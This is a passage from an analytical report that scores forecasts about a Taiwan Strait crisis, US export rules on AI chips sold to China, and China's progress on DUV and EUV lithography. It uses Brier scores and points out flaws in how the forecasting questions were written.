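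In the 2022 poll, 4% of the 170 scholars with expertise in East Asia expected force and 82% said they did not. Among the other scholars, 8% expected it and 68% said they did not. The difference between 82% and 68% is much too large to be chance, but the difference between 4% and 8% could be, because only seven East Asia specialists said yes. People who knew the region were more willing to rule out an attack, and they were right on the ordinary reading of "military force".

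### Was there a crisis in 2024?

CSIS ran the survey closest to a proper forecast, with a Taiwanese defence think tank, just before Taiwan's presidential election. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024) questioned 52 American and 35 Taiwanese specialists between 28 November and 15 December 2023. About 67% of the Americans and 57% of the Taiwanese thought a Taiwan Strait crisis likely or very likely in 2024. The question had a deadline, and the survey defined a crisis as a situation similar to that of 1995–96, with a significant rise in tension, at least one major Chinese exercise meant to coerce Taiwan, and new threats to use force.

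In January Taiwan elected William Lai, whom Beijing considers an ardent supporter of independence. On 23 May, three days after Lai took office, China began a two-day exercise around Taiwan and its outlying islands. On 14 October, four days after Lai's National Day speech, Chinese forces surrounded Taiwan again and practised blockading its ports. Two days later, a Chinese government spokesman said Beijing would never promise to renounce force.

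The definition of a crisis requires a situation similar to 1995–96, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan's ports and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. Nothing like that happened in 2024. There were major exercises and renewed threats that year, so anyone who treats the definition as a checklist will probably call it a crisis. But Lin and colleagues, who call the events of August 2022 the Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis, describe the major exercises of April 2023 only as an escalation. By that standard, 2024 looks more like April 2023 than a fifth crisis.

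The table scores both groups under both verdicts. The specialists gave no numbers, so the table uses two invented sets of probabilities for their answers. In the first, "likely" and "very likely" count as 60% and every other answer counts as 40%. In the second, the figures are 80% and 20%.

| Group and assumed meaning | Average probability | Score if 2024 was a crisis | Score if it wasn't |
|---|---|---|---|
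| Americans, 60% and 40% | 53% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Taiwanese, 60% and 40% | 51% | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Americans, 80% and 20% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Taiwanese, 80% and 20% | 54% | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Which group showed better judgement depends on whether 2024 counts as a crisis. If it does, both groups beat the score of 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50%, and the Americans did better than the Taiwanese. If it doesn't, both did worse than 0.25 and the Taiwanese did better. In either case, the size of the lead depends on what probability we assume "likely" meant.

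A second survey question, which has a clearer answer, was about the most escalatory thing Beijing would do by the end of 2024 if it disliked the election result. About 60% of the Americans chose large exercises with temporary blockade-like effects, and only a handful expected a quarantine, a blockade or an invasion. Among the Taiwanese, 43% chose exercises, 49% thought Beijing would stop at non-military measures and 9% expected a quarantine. Large exercises were the right answer, or at least the closest, because Chinese forces rehearsed a blockade without imposing one.

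The Americans also did well on timing. Those who thought Beijing wouldn't wait for Lai's policies tended to expect its strongest response after the inauguration, whereas more of the Taiwanese expected it before. (The 42% of Americans who said Beijing *would* wait for Lai's policies could claim a success as well, because Beijing presented the May exercise as punishment for "separatist acts".)

The specialists did well on this question, but it was not very hard. China had held a major exercise in each of the two previous years, so a forecaster who knew only that would have put the chance of another well above 50%. The survey's best evidence of skill is that so few specialists predicted a blockade or an invasion in an election year.

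Two news headlines about the survey were both fair, but a reader who saw only one would have come away either worried or reassured. The Hill's *Crisis in the Taiwan Strait likely in 2024, experts say* led with the 67% and 57% figures. Business Insider's *China doesn't have the military power to successfully invade Taiwan* led with a question about military strength. Only 27% of the Americans agreed that China could carry out an invasion with its current forces.

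### Blockade and quarantine

Specialists were much more worried about force short of an invasion. In the 2022 CSIS survey, 30% thought China was likely to deliberately use such force within ten years, for example in a blockade, and another 22% thought it very likely. Only 5% called it unlikely. Mastro's prediction of "some sort of use of force" was therefore much closer to her colleagues' opinion than her 100% estimate makes it seem, although her prediction covered only five years.

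Metaculus forecasters also think a blockade is more likely than an invasion. They put the chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030 at 40%, or roughly 70% over ten years if the risk is spread evenly. That is consistent with a specialist calling a blockade "likely" within ten years. The RAND crowd's far lower estimate fits the specialists' answers much less well.

In the late-2023 survey, Lin and colleagues distinguished a blockade by China's armed forces from a quarantine, in which coast guard or other law enforcement ships restrict trade. They asked about each under two assumptions about Beijing's aims. If Beijing wanted only to punish Taiwan within the next five years, 65% of the Americans and 66% of the Taiwanese expected a quarantine of outlying islands such as Kinmen. Most of the Taiwanese (71%) also expected a quarantine of the main island, but a slim majority of the Americans did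 not think it likely. If Beijing wanted immediate unification, about 80% of both groups expected a blockade with heavy use of force.

That 80% for a blockade applies only if Beijing decides to force unification at once, and the specialists gave no probability for that. Someone who saw a 5% chance of such an attempt, and an 80% chance of a blockade if it happened, would put the chance of a blockade by that route at only 4%. Nobody outside China's leadership will know for certain whether the condition was met, so the answers can't be scored even if a blockade happens. The survey would have been more useful if it had also asked how likely each event was without assuming anything about Beijing's aims.

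The RAND forecast has a clear deadline and a number, but it is too narrow for a chip buyer because it covers only action by the People's Liberation Army against the main island. It probably wouldn't count a quarantine run by the coast guard, which the specialists thought was the most likely action if Beijing wanted to put pressure on Taiwan. The forecast could be accurate even while Chinese ships were turning back tankers. Taiwan imports nearly 98% of its energy, and most of the specialists thought it could hold out for no more than three months against a full blockade without substantial American military help. A quarantine might be looser, but chip factories need constant power. A chip buyer would learn more from a forecast of whether Chinese coast guard ships will stop or divert fuel shipments bound for Taiwan's main island for at least seven days before a stated date.

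## Predicting US rules on selling AI chips to China

Forecasts about Taiwan are hard to check because there has been no invasion. US rules on selling AI chips to China have changed every few months since the start of 2025, so forecasts about them should be easier to check. Forecasting sites recorded both a final crowd probability and an outcome for three questions about these rules and related controls. The crowds gave all three low probabilities, the answer to each was no, and the scores were excellent. But for two of them, the US government had imposed a closely related restriction before the deadline.

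### From the first ban to the data centre rule

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then sold China the A800, a version of the A100 that stayed within the limits. After the government extended the ban to the A800, Nvidia designed the H20. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* (July 2025) describes the H20 as poor for training large models but ideal for running them.

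| Date | US decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans chips as powerful as the A100 or better | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to weaker chips, including the A800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricts exports of the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Tighter |
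| May 2025 | Says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Promises licences for the H20 | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allows licensed sales of the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The halt in H20 sales to China lasted about three months. The government restricted the chip in a letter to Nvidia on 9 April 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the White House had promised to grant licences. Fortune (2025) reported in August that the government expected 15% of the revenue in return.

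In December Trump went further and approved the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. Under a rule of 13 January 2026, the government would review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal (Tang and Tran, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). Shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American users. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, also had to pass through a US testing laboratory so that the government could charge a 25% tariff.

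Beijing then resisted the purchases. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) called deliveries negligible. The first chips arrived in August under case-by-case Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

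Two days later the US data centre rule took effect. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the rule covers advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 H200s. The rule also formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had said 18 months earlier it would not enforce.

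### The A800 question

In late June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington was considering new limits on AI chips. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 November 2023, will the US impose new export restrictions* (2023) asked whether the limits would stop Nvidia from selling the A800 to China without a licence. Restrictions counted only from "the effective date of a rule published by the US government". The crowd's final forecast was 10%, and the question resolved as no.

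The dates in the table come from a filing by Nvidia (2023), Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) and the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | The government announces the rule, and Nvidia tells investors that it covers the A800 and takes effect after 30 days |
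| 23 October | The government tells Nvidia that the licence requirement applies to its chips immediately |
| 25 October | The government publishes the rule |
| 10 November | The question closes as no |
| 17 November | The rule takes effect |

The question was resolved correctly, because its criteria mentioned only the effective date in the published rule, which fell a week after the deadline. But a government order had already required Nvidia to have a licence to ship the A800 from 23 October, 18 days before the question closed. That order didn't change the effective date in the published rule.

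For anyone buying or selling the chips, the answer was yes. On 1 November, Fortune (2023) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia might have to cancel $5 billion of Chinese orders. The company had been rushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the mid-November date. The 10% forecast did not mean that a Chinese buyer had a 90% chance of getting its chips.

The crowd's Brier score was 0.01. If the site had counted the order to Nvidia, it would have been 0.81.

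The final forecast is also weak evidence of whether the crowd had seen the rule coming. By early November the rule was public, and forecasters only had to predict whether the site would count the immediate order. The forecasts from before 17 October would be a much better test, but they would need careful reading because a forecaster had to combine two probabilities. Suppose that in September someone saw a 60% chance that Washington would announce restrictions on the A800 before the deadline and, if it did, a 25% chance that they would also take effect in time. The correct forecast was then 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%. A reader who saw only the 15% would have thought that the forecaster considered the policy unlikely.

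Good Judgment Open could have avoided this by asking separately whether the government would announce restrictions and whether Nvidia would have to stop shipping. Also, only 51 forecasters answered the question, compared with an average of 200 for the site's older questions.

### SMIC and the 2025 controls

Something similar had happened in 2020 with SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American firms cannot supply without a licence. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States add SMIC to the Entity List* (2020) opened on 16 September and covered the period to 14 October. The 85 forecasters' final probability of a listing was 18%, and the government did not list SMIC by that date.

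However, the Commerce Department had told the chip industry in September that SMIC was subject to controls on military users, according to the background to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject*. Suppliers therefore already needed licences for some of what they sold to SMIC. The department added SMIC to the Entity List in December, about two months after the deadline, and said it would by default refuse licences for items needed only for the most advanced chipmaking.

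The crowd gave SMIC an 18% chance of being listed within four weeks. An 18% chance every four weeks adds up to about 45% over twelve (1 − 0.82³), so a forecaster who believed that would not have been surprised by a listing before the end of the year. Someone deciding whether to ship machines to SMIC in 2021 needed a forecast covering a longer period.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered controls on AI chips, cloud access to AI computing and the weights of AI models (the learned numbers that make a model work). The final forecast was 5%, and no qualifying controls appeared. To count, a measure had to take effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025 and could not target a single country or company. The H20 restriction met neither condition, because it came in April and concerned sales to China. Even an accurate forecast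 on this question was therefore almost no help to a planner worried about Nvidia's Chinese business.

Snapshots from RAND imply that the crowd's forecast was 55% on 9 May and 29% on 24 October. According to RAND, it had fallen to 9% by mid-December, and it ended at 5%. The May forecast was reasonable, since the government was about to promise a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, and a broad replacement might have counted. The May forecast scores 0.30, and the final one scores 0.0025.

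Most of that improvement came from the passage of time. If the risk had been spread evenly over the period, a forecaster who gave 55% in May and learned nothing afterwards should have given about 20% on 24 October and 5% in mid-December. The crowd lowered its forecast more slowly than that. A final forecast from the last days of a question is therefore a poor measure of foresight, but both the RAND archive and Good Judgment Open display it prominently.

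The table shows how the three crowds scored, and how they would have scored if the related restriction had counted.

| Question | Final forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Score if the related restriction had counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC on the Entity List by 14 October 2020 | 18% | No | 0.0324 | 0.6724 |
| A800 restricted before 10 November 2023 | 10% | No | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| Broad new AI controls, May to December 2025 | 5% | No | 0.0025 | None in the period |

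The last column measures how wrong a planner would have been if they had used the forecasts to answer a different question. It isn't a fair measure of the forecasters, who would have given higher probabilities to broader questions.

Another narrowly decided question, Metaculus' *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed*, drew about 1,800 forecasters and resolved as no in March 2026. During the period it covered, Washington approved the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever let China buy, but the question required a better chip. The Metaculus record doesn't include a final probability, so the question can't go in the table.

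### What analysts and executives expected

Many of the claims commentators made about the same decisions were conditional, so nobody can score them unless the conditions are met.

In June 2025, while the H20 restriction was in force, Huang said that Nvidia would leave China out of its financial forecasts, according to Fortune (2025). Washington reversed the restriction a month later. Huang's decision would have been wrong as a prediction of US policy, but it was a good guide to sales, because China then refused to let the chips in. In August Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that the company could sell up to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if the politics allowed it. China's refusal meant that this condition wasn't met.

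Rhodium's July 2025 analysis has held up better than most. It pointed out that the argument for selling the H20, which was to prevent the Chinese firm Huawei from having the market to itself, could also justify selling more powerful chips as Huawei improved. Washington approved the H200 five months later. Rhodium also questioned the assumption that Beijing would not interfere, a subject that no question in the table above covered. It suggested that scrutiny of Malaysia and Singapore could lead to stricter licensing there, and the November 2026 rule introduced licence requirements for both. Rhodium gave no probabilities and often wrote "could", so its analysis has no Brier score, but a planner who read it would have known which developments to watch.

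The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank that opposed the H200 sales, published its paper a week after Trump announced them. CFR said that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power that year than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029. The three million figure was an assumption rather than a forecast. CFR considered it modest because it was about 9% of the computing power Nvidia would produce, and China had once provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue.

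In CFR's scenario, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would each have received 750,000 H200s in 2026, three million in total. Washington ruled this out within a month. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a think tank brief on the January rule, estimated that the cap would allow about 890,000 chips. Beijing then kept most of those out. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about 3% of the three million. Adding all the chips in Hong Kong would still leave the total below 700,000. AsiaOne reports that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each.

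The conditional claim may well still be right about what three million chips would have done. CFR was arguing against the sales, much as Admiral Davidson was arguing for resources when he warned about Taiwan. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) estimated Chinese demand for the H200 at $40–50 billion if nothing constrained it, and that figure should also be cited with its condition. Nvidia's $2.4 billion quarter was about a twentieth of that estimate.

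CFR made one firm claim about Beijing, that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", most likely meant to get the United States to approve better chips. On the US intelligence agencies' scale, "almost certainly" means 95% to 99%. But when Washington offered the much better H200, Beijing restricted that too. China may be holding out for an even better chip, and outsiders can't check its motives. But it more likely wants to depend less on American technology, so 95% looks far too high.

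IAPS predicted unconditionally that Nvidia and its competitors would sell hundreds of thousands of H200s and similar chips to customers in China. Whether that came true depends on whether chips in Hong Kong count as sales to China, and a forecasting question about H200 exports could resolve as yes or no for the same reason. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the 600,000 chips there might count as exports to China even though they had not reached the mainland. If only deliveries to mainland data centres count, the figure so far is probably below 100,000.

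Tang and Tran were more cautious. In February 2026 they wrote that Beijing was "unlikely to allow unrestricted absorption" of the chips, and cited reports that it sometimes required buyers to take a minimum share of Chinese chips as well. They were right, though reports of a Chinese block had already appeared in January. The outcome was less obvious in December 2025, when people in China were debating whether to buy the chips, as Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes.

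Much of the American debate was about what would happen after the chips reached China. Chris McGuire of CFR, a former State Department official, wrote about what the January regulation would permit. He had already called Trump's decision "a transformational moment for U.S. technology policy" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CNAS (2026) warned that Chinese buyers could easily pass the chips on to others, including the armed forces. On the other side, ITIF (2025) argued that China would get good American chips but not the best ones. These arguments may all be sound, but they gave a chip supplier little help in estimating how many H200s China would let in.

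Traders on a prediction market bet on a simpler question, whether Nvidia's H200 chips would reach China before 2027. In late May they expected that the chips would, according to Octagon AI's *Nvidia H200 chips delivered to China before 2027?* (2026). The first chips arrived in August, but a supplier also needed to know how many would follow.

This is the closest the record comes to a matched comparison, but the match is poor because IAPS was predicting how many chips companies would sell, while the traders were predicting whether chips would arrive. None of the commentators discussed here gave a probability for any of the three scored questions, so there are no true matches, with the same event and deadline and a probability from each side. The record therefore can't show whether forecasters or commentators are better at predicting US chip rules.

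### Why the decisions are hard to predict

Very few people make these decisions. The H20 reversal came four days after one meeting between Trump and Huang. Huang, who resigned in November 2026, also lobbied for months for the H200 approval. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The bureau announced the data centre rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. A forecaster with excellent contacts in the bureau might therefore have missed the rule.

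If the decisive evidence is a private conversation at the White House, a thousand forecasters may all lack it, and averaging or extremizing their forecasts can't supply it. An insider might do better, but insiders have reasons to mislead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate that the US would not exchange chips for rare earths, the metals whose export China was restricting. Weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the H20 reversal had been a concession to get rare earth magnets.

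The government also reverses its decisions quickly. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* called the H200 approval the "latest pendulum swing". The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) records that a month earlier the administration had decided against selling China a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer and more powerful design. The April 2025 restriction on the H20 was especially easy to undo because the government had imposed it by letter and never followed up with a published rule.

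The timeline contains six rule changes from January 2025 to November 2026, an average of one every 4.4 months. If changes came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any six months would be about 74%, so a planner can be fairly confident that the rules will change soon. Three of the six changes tightened the rules and three loosened them, so the recent base rate doesn't help predict whether the next change will tighten or loosen them.

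Morrison Foerster considers the long-term trend "clear", because the government has extended its controls, with interruptions, since 2022. The controls do cover a wider range of goods and activities than they did then. But the best chip that China may legally buy is much more powerful than the A100, which Washington had banned by the end of 2022, so by that measure the rules have loosened. A commentator could therefore correctly say that controls were tightening or loosening, depending on the measure.

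Finally, the other government has a say, and so does the seller. For a Chinese company to receive an H200, Washington has to license the sale, Beijing has to allow the import and Nvidia has to ship it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that Washington will keep granting licences for the next six months, and a 30% chance that Beijing will allow large-scale imports if it does. The chance of large deliveries is then at most 21%. Most of the uncertainty is in Beijing, but the forecasting questions were nearly all about Washington. (Whether the controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking is a separate matter, which affects how long Beijing can afford to refuse.)

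American officials worry about how much computing power Chinese companies can use, and even a perfect forecast of chip deliveries to China would miss part of it. Chinese companies can also train models on chips they rent in data centres abroad. The November 2026 rule gives data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. How much computing power those companies have in 2027 will depend heavily on how many licences Washington grants, and its record on the H20 and H200 suggests that it may change its initial decisions.

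## Predicting how fast China would learn to make advanced chips

The longer Chinese factories take to make good AI chips, the more Beijing loses by rejecting Nvidia's. Their hardest problem is lithography, in which a machine shines light through a patterned mask to print circuits on a silicon wafer. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls lithography China's "most stubborn bottleneck", although Chinese firms have made progress with other kinds of chipmaking equipment.

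Two kinds of lithography machine matter for AI chips. An immersion DUV machine shines 193-nanometre deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water onto the wafer. An EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometre extreme ultraviolet light, which it makes by firing a laser at droplets of tin. A factory with only DUV machines can make 7-nanometre-generation chips by printing a layer in several passes (multipatterning), but it will struggle to make anything finer in volume.

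The Dutch firm ASML makes the only commercial EUV lithography machines and cannot sell them to China. It also has 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by the AI Futures Project, a research group that mainly forecasts AI. Predictions about Chinese chipmaking therefore depend heavily on when forecasters expect China to build its own EUV and immersion DUV machines.

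### A panel against a crowd

RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares a forecasting crowd with a Delphi panel, in which specialists give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and revise over several rounds. Both groups forecast progress on the same technology by the same dates, so this is the closest thing to a fair comparison on a question that matters to AI.

The crowd made its forecasts on the RAND site between 22 October and 30 November 2024. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) ended with a forecast of 37% for an immersion machine before 1 January 2026. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) ended with 45% for an EUV machine before 1 January 2030. The DUV machine had to process at least 140 wafers an hour and the EUV machine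 at least 90, about half the speed of ASML's latest models. Machines used only for research, prototypes or demonstrations did not count.

According to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), a short summary of the report, the panel was slightly more accurate. That lead can only reflect the DUV question, because the EUV question remains open for another three years.

The answer to the DUV question was almost certainly no, which gives the crowd a Brier score of 0.37², or 0.137. In September 2025 SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a firm linked to Huawei, and mass production was planned for 2027 at the earliest. Tom's Hardware reports that the first machines were due at Chinese chipmakers during 2026, for validation rather than volume output, and that nobody had disclosed how many wafers an hour they could process. ASML's current flagship can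 process 330.

One such result can't show much about who forecasts better. Even if a panel had given the DUV machine no chance, and so got a perfect score of 0, the result would have favoured it over the crowd by only 1 to 0.63, or about 1.6 to one. A panel that said 30% would have scored 0.09, which looks much better than the crowd's score, but the result would have favoured that panel by only 1.1 to one.

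The design also limits what we can learn from the contest about specialists. Ying Yi Dang, the RAND fellow who helped write the questions, told the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024 that her team would compare the crowd with RAND's own analysts. Chip policy analysts know far more about lithography than most forecasters do, but they don't build the machines. The crowd also had less reason than usual to try hard, because the site did not score either question.

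Even so, the crowd's 37% was too high given what people knew in 2024. China's main lithography firm, SMEE, had built a prototype 90-nanometre DUV machine in 2011 but had sold hardly any since, and it had never shipped an immersion machine. Getting from there to a fast production model in 13 months would have been extraordinary, and the panel reportedly stressed how little time there was. Some forecasters may have been allowing for an exaggerated company announcement, since the criteria accepted such announcements as evidence.

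An earlier question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new lithography machine* (2022), was one anyone could check, because it depended only on what SMEE offered on its website. But a new listing would have settled the question without showing that any factory could use the machine. SMEE was already offering the 90-nanometre machine that chipmakers didn't want.

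### ASML's history as a base rate

Specialists can start with how long the same work took ASML. The AI Futures Project used two methods to predict dates for China from that history. The first starts from the year China began working on a technology and adds the time the world's chip industry needed to develop it. The second matches China's best current machine to an old ASML model and adds the years ASML needed to advance from there.

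| Machine | Starting point in China | Years it took elsewhere | Estimate for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 30 | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV | SMEE's first, simpler DUV machine, 2011 | 27 | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 8 to 11 | 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV | The Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | 23 | 2038 |
| EUV | Start of serious development, 2021 | 23 | 2044 |
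| EUV | Prototype, 2025 | 12 to 14 | 2037 to 2039 |

The DUV dates are for machines good enough to make 7-nanometre chips commercially, and the EUV dates are for commercial production of 5-nanometre chips. RAND's questions required only a machine that could work at a certain speed, a milestone that should come earlier. ASML made its EUV demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008 and began shipping its first high-volume model in 2017. If China's 2025 prototype is at the same stage as the demonstration machines, China would begin high-volume shipments in 2034–2036 at ASML's pace of nine to eleven years. To meet RAND's deadline, China would have to do that work in under five years, about twice as fast as ASML.

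According to an account on SemiWiki, the Chinese government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. On their timetable, the prototype would make its first working chips around when RAND's question requires a fast production machine. The crowd's 45% forecast now looks far too high, though the crowd made it a year before anyone had reported the prototype.

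A base rate from one company is unreliable, and the AI Futures Project gives several reasons why China could move faster than it suggests. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before settling on tin, and China can skip that step. Chinese firms can hire former ASML engineers, and hackers have broken into ASML several times. The state investment fund for chips is looking to spend $48 billion in its third phase, and lithography is an explicit target. China may also have a complete machine to study. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) report in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that the US Commerce Department told ASML in June that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China.

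Even if China copied an EUV machine, it would still lack ASML's suppliers. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, some of which led the world in optics or lasers before EUV work began. Chinese firms make less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings (photoresists) that China uses for the main kinds of DUV machine, and they have barely started on coatings for EUV. Toolmakers also need chip factories to run thousands of wafers through an immature machine and report what went wrong, but any factory that can get an ASML machine loses money by doing that.

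The effect of AI is the hardest factor to estimate. Coding agents can already help write the millions of lines of software in an EUV machine, and better simulations could replace some physical experiments. Even if AI and everything else let China work at twice ASML's pace from the 2025 prototype, commercial 5-nanometre production would not begin until 2031 or 2032.

### Trade figures and a tournament

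Questions about Chinese chipmaking on Foretell, the first version of the RAND site, relied on published trade figures, which need no interpretation. The crowd's favourite answer was correct on the question about equipment makers' revenue from China, but RAND records only 84 forecasts from 63 people, so most of them probably answered just once.

The crowd did less well on a companion question about the value of China's equipment imports in 2021. It gave a combined 44% probability to the ranges up to $30 billion, but RAND shows that the actual figure was higher.

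Foretell used these questions to judge which of four futures was arriving. In one of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's scenarios, the United States and its allies tighten controls on chips but continue to sell China most of the machines. China then subsidises its chipmakers, buys more foreign equipment and starts to make its own advanced chips. Even a correct forecast of a trade figure can leave a planner unsure what caused the figure. High imports in 2021, for example, fit this scenario, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that Chinese firms stocked up because they expected a ban.

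Metaculus later ran a tournament on Chinese AI chips to support research at the think tank IAPS. One question, by DerMannOhneEigenschaften (2023), in *Will any of the following Western AI chip makers*, covers whether AMD, Nvidia or Google will have AI chips made in China before 2033. In October 2025, 35 forecasters gave each company a 5% chance. Metaculus had similar small crowds on related questions:

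| Event | Deadline | Forecast, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure buys AI chips made in China | Before 2028 | 14% |
| Google Cloud buys AI chips made in China | Before 2028 | 14.2% |
| Microsoft Azure buys AI chips designed by a Chinese firm | Before 2028 | 5% |
| A Chinese manufacturer has 20% or more of the world market for contract chipmaking | Before 2033 | 70% |

The forecasts for Microsoft are hard to reconcile with the ones for the chip designers. Forecasters gave Microsoft a 14% chance of buying AI chips made in China but only a 5% chance of buying Chinese designs, which leaves at least 9 percentage points for foreign designs made in Chinese factories. Yet AMD, Nvidia and Google, which design most non-Chinese AI chips, each had a 5% chance of using a Chinese factory, with five more years to do it. The forecasts could still be consistent, because the three companies' chances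 could add up. But the companies face the same export rules and political pressure, so probably either all of them would use Chinese factories or none would. Each question had 30 to 40 forecasters, and the most likely explanation for the mismatch is that different people answered different questions.

The 70% forecast is compatible with the others, because market share counts every kind of chip. The forecasters seem to have expected China to become a very large producer of ordinary chips while Western companies had their AI chips made elsewhere. None of these questions can resolve as no before 2028, so it is too early to judge the forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's questions about the 2030s. Another problem is that Metaculus scheduled the question about Western chip designers to resolve in February 2030, almost three years before the deadline in the question's title.

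### Would the controls cripple China or backfire?

Commentators have been more definite than either the crowd or the panel. Some expected the controls to hold China back for a very long time. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in 2024 that the ban on EUV sales would leave the Chinese chip industry 10 to 15 years behind, according to TrendForce, citing the Dutch newspaper NRC.

If Fouquet meant that China would take 10 to 15 years to catch up, nobody can score the claim before 2034. If he meant that China is 10 to 15 years behind now, the claim can be tested, but the result depends on whether one measures chips or lithography machines. SMIC's best process with a workable yield is 7 nanometres, a level at which TSMC began producing in 2018, so China is about eight years behind in chips, which is less than Fouquet's range. Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype lithography machine resembles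 what ASML had in 2007, so the gap in machines is about 18 years, which is more than his range.

China's gap in advanced chips differs from its gap in lithography because SMIC makes its chips on machines it bought from ASML. Yu (2026), in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, describes a "near-frenzied" expansion of Chinese production capacity. A planner who judged China's chip output by its ability to build lithography machines would badly underestimate that output in the short run.

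A stronger claim on the same side, that the controls would stop China making AI chips in quantity, has done poorly. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that in 2026 China's several hundred DUV machines can "almost certainly" print millions of high-end logic dies (single chips before packaging), which Huawei will package into AI chips. AEI, a Washington think tank, wants tighter limits on those machines, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Its estimate also counts dies the machines can print, not finished AI chips. *American Affairs* reports that SMIC is pushing its DUV machines beyond what ASML designed them for, often with low and inconsistent yields, and every AI chip also needs fast memory, which US rules restrict. But even if most of the dies fail, China would still have a substantial AI chip industry.

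The controls do seem to have slowed progress in quality. In ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), the analyst G. Dan Hutcheson says that Chinese firms were two generations behind both ten and five years earlier, and that little had changed. ITIF put SMIC about five years behind TSMC. Since then TSMC has begun making 2-nanometre chips, while SMIC has not achieved a viable yield at 5. By the industry's generation names (7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometres), SMIC is now three generations behind. Hutcheson's claim of a steady gap if anything overestimated China, and it is far easier to check than his later prediction that a conflict over Taiwan would start in 2027.

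Testing a claim that the controls would cripple Chinese *AI* requires a different measure, such as how many months the best Chinese model trails the best American one, and a stated threshold for "crippled". Chinese companies also use imported chips and rent computing power abroad, so their models can be much better than Chinese factories alone would allow.

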